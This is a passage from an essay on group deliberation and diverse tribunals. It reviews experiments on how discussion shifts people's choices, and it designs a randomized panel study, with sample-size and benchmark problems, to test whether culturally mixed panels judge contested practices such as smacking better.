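*Deliberation and Polarization* reports an experiment that varied the mix of values directly. People divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation, alone and in groups. Some groups contained people who had made similar choices, and others mixed selfish and generous people. Discussion moved both kinds of group towards the middle. Selfish people in mixed groups changed most, keeping less, while generous people kept slightly more. The effect disappeared when people decided alone again. *Deliberation in group decisions*, a working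 paper with a closely matching design, also reports that groups tended to decide unanimously even when the rules did not require it.

The refugees gained from this, at least while the discussion lasted. But the change was better for everyone only if the generous people had been giving too much, because by their own original standard the mixed groups made them slightly worse.

The experiments give conflicting results on whether discussion changes minds. In the 2019 study by Navajas and colleagues, people at one extreme in the groups that agreed moved towards the other extreme in their private ratings afterwards. The experiments used different questions and gave participants different amounts of time, which may explain the conflict. A tribunal could find out whether discussion changes its own members' minds by asking them for a private judgment after each ruling. If several unanimous rulings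 had little private support, outsiders would have less reason to treat unanimity as evidence.

### How to test the judgment of values

A decisive experiment would randomly assign people to panels and give every panel the same case files and witnesses. Some panels would have members from a single culture, some would have members from several, and some would include people with direct experience of the practice in question. Members should be about equally good at reading evidence, so that a difference in ability isn't mistaken for an effect of diversity. The researchers could then compare these panels with panels of the people who scored highest at reading evidence.

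Everyone would give a private judgment before the discussion and another after the ruling. The first would show whether members of the mixed panels thought differently, and the second whether they accepted the ruling. Sommers's results suggest also telling some uniform panels that they will have to explain their ruling to a mixed audience. If that made them as careful as the mixed panels, a tribunal could get part of the benefit of diversity without changing its membership.

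The experiment would have to be large because each panel gives only one ruling per case, however many members it has. If one kind of panel were right 60% of the time and another 70%, researchers would need about 360 panels of each kind, each judging one case, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. With nine members per panel, that is more than 6,000 people in total. Each panel could judge several cases, but rulings by the same nine people are not fully independent evidence.

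All this assumes that the researchers can tell which rulings are right. They can count factual errors, as Sommers did. They could also test equal treatment by changing details that shouldn't matter. For example, two files might describe the same blows and injuries to a child, but in one the family's religion is familiar and in the other it is unfamiliar. If otherwise similar panels regularly excluded the practice in the unfamiliar family and tolerated it in the familiar one, at least some of their rulings would be wrong, and the researchers wouldn't have to decide which. This is probably the best available test, because people on both sides of the smacking debate could accept it. But it only detects inconsistency, so panels that tolerated slavery in every religion would pass.

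Researchers could instead ask a higher panel to review the rulings, as an appeal court does. The political scientist Maya Sen found that higher courts in the United States overturn the decisions of Black federal judges more often than those of comparable white judges, even when the same president appointed them. In *Is Justice Really Blind?*, an earlier version of the study, she describes the reason as "not straightforward". The gap was no different in more conservative appeal courts, so ideology doesn't seem to explain it. Black judges could be making more mistakes, or the reviewing judges could be biased. A review panel in the experiment could be similarly biased, and the result would then depend on who sat on it.

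Another benchmark is what people would think after much more reflection. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, discuss "full-consideration" attitudes, roughly those people would hold if they had unlimited information and had thought everything through. Nobody can observe these attitudes, but researchers could approximate them by having a separate group study smacking for several months, then compare the panels' rulings with that group's conclusions. Ignorance and haste would count against a panel on this test. But the test would not give the right answer if the group reasoned carefully from bad values, and groups that began with different values might still disagree after several months.

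Choosing any benchmark for the final verdict therefore means taking a side on some of the questions the panels are answering. Panels that included defenders of smacking would tend to score badly if the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child chose the correct answers on that question, and well if The Christian Institute chose them. To reduce the problem, people on both sides could agree on several benchmarks before the experiment begins, and the researchers could report the results by each. A mixed panel that did better by all of them would be impressive. If it did better by one side's benchmark and worse by the other's, the experiment would have measured whose values the panel shared rather than how well it judged.
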